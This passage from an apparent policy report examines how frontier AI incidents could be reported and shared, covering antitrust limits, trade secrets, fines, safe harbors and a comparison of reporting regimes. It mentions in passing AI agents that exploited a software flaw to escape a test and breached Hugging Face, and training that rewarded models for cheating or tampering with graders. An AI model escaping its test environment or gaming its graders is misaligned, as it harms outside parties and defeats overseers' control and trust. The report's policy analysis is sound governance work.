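Lessons from an incident may also need to reach other countries. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, the AI Office could warn an American agency about a report from a lab operating in Europe.

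*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Contributors to the report, which was produced for the World Internet Conference, included staff from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. It recommends coordinated reporting so that a finding in one region can protect people in others, but it does not require any lab to take part.

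### What discourages labs from sharing

Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, so lawyers may worry when rival labs meet to exchange information. The risk depends on what they discuss. If one lab tells the others that a test environment has an open internet connection, each can fix its own tests and keep competing. If the labs also agree to delay their next models, they limit what customers can buy, which is much harder to defend without government approval.

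US law already provides some protection for sharing information about cyber threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain threat information for cybersecurity purposes. It also protects them from some lawsuits over the sharing.

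A warning about the software flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited would fit that law fairly well. A warning that training had rewarded models for cheating might not, because it concerns a model's behavior rather than a particular threat to a computer system. Congress could extend the exemption to AI safety findings while continuing to exclude prices, customers and launch dates. It would also have to keep the exemption in force, since the 2015 law was originally due to expire after ten years.

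#### Trade secrets and help for attackers

A detailed report could reveal how a lab trains its models. The same kind of concern led Tesla and Waymo to withhold safety information. Under SB 53, officials must consider trade secrets before forwarding a report. A better arrangement would share the lesson without the training method, for example by advising competitors to check whether their graders reward tampering.

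A public report on how agents escaped a test might also teach attackers how to break into similar systems. Security researchers handle this problem by telling the software's maker first and publishing details after there has been time for a fix. OpenAI took the first step when it reported a flaw to JFrog on July 6. Labs could receive the same early warning, followed by a public account.

Permanent secrecy also has a drawback. Arnold and Llerena observe that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI's competitors. These people could ask them only because the basic facts were public.

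#### Lawsuits and penalties

A company's incident report can be used as evidence against it. California's attorney general investigated the Hugging Face breach, and the state later sued OpenAI. The European Commission offers limited reassurance by saying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* states that New York's reporting duties leave existing legal remedies intact, so filing a report there gives a company no general immunity.

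In the earlier worked example, lab B lost 23.5 if it disclosed and 50 if it stayed silent and was discovered, so it was better off staying silent only if the chance of discovery was below 47%. If disclosure also brings lawsuits that add 5 to the loss, that threshold rises to 57%, and the lab has more reason to stay silent. A safe harbor that removed those lawsuits would return the threshold to 47%.

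Small fines for failing to report barely matter by comparison. Suppose lab B's 100 represents $10 billion in annual revenue. A $1 million fine, California's maximum, adds only 0.01 to the cost of being caught and leaves the threshold at 47%. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the EU's maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A 3% fine, or $300 million, would lower the threshold to about 44%. Both thresholds depend on invented costs, but the difference between the maximum fines is real.

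New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A stronger threat is the state's ban on large developers operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The ban gives developers a reason to register, but it does not by itself punish a registered company that hides an incident.

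*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests another incentive: a deposit that each developer would pay before joining a reporting program and get back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. In the worked example, losing a deposit of 10 for hiding an incident would lower the threshold from 47% to about 39%. Like the fee and subsidy in Gordon and colleagues' model, the deposit requires someone to judge how members behave, but it requires much less information about their potential losses.

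### Would a safe harbor protect negligence?

A safe harbor could let a careless lab escape the consequences of its mistakes. It might run a dangerous test with poor controls, report the damage promptly and claim protection from penalties. If the protection also blocked lawsuits, a company like Hugging Face could be left to pay for a failure it had no part in. Competitors that had spent more on safety would also be at a disadvantage.

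This is a good argument against broad immunity, but a safe harbor can be much narrower. NASA's reporting system for pilots, for example, excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI version could protect reports of near misses, prevent regulators from using the report itself to set a penalty, and leave victims free to sue over actual harm.

In OpenAI's case, a safe harbor could have protected a prompt report of the July 5 discovery without protecting the decision to resume testing two days later or the damage to Hugging Face that followed. OpenAI would then have had a reason to report the warning and a stronger reason to fix the problem before resuming testing.

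Protection should also be limited for repeated failures. The FAA's rule for pilots, which requires five years without a violation, may be too strict for a lab that runs thousands of tests. Protection could instead end if the same fault recurred after the lab had time to correct it. Regulators would need evidence of how labs respond to such a rule, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot program is sensible.

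A safe harbor for companies also leaves out many people who notice problems first. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that outside evaluators are not protected from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation. A vendor such as Irregular may see the same fault at several labs, but a lab could drop it for reporting the fault.

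### Comparing the designs

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems by features such as the incidents they cover, how authorities enforce them and what happens after a report. The table uses similar features to compare the AI rules with the older systems for airlines and nuclear plants.

| Design | Covers near misses? | Do rivals receive lessons? | Protection for reporters | Independent investigation | Penalty for staying out |
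|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only some cases of deception | Not directly; the state produces an anonymized annual summary | Confidential reports; protection for some employees | Not required | Up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act | Only some cases of deception | Not directly, but the state could add sharing rules | Confidential reports; no general immunity | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate |
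| EU AI Act and code | Mostly not | No requirement | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing | Not required | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Can do, voluntarily | Yes, but only members | Limits on how members use the information | No | No fine; no access to members' warnings |
| NASA's aviation reporting system | Yes | Yes, through public reports and alerts | Names removed; relief from some penalties | No, but the NTSB investigates accidents separately | No fine; no relief from penalties |
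| INPO | Yes | Yes, through a private site for operators | Plant names removed from shared lessons | No, but the NRC inspects plants separately | Possible loss of insurance |
| GovAI's proposal | Yes | Yes | Safe harbors, starting with pilot programs | Required for sufficiently serious cases | Would depend on the law adopting it |
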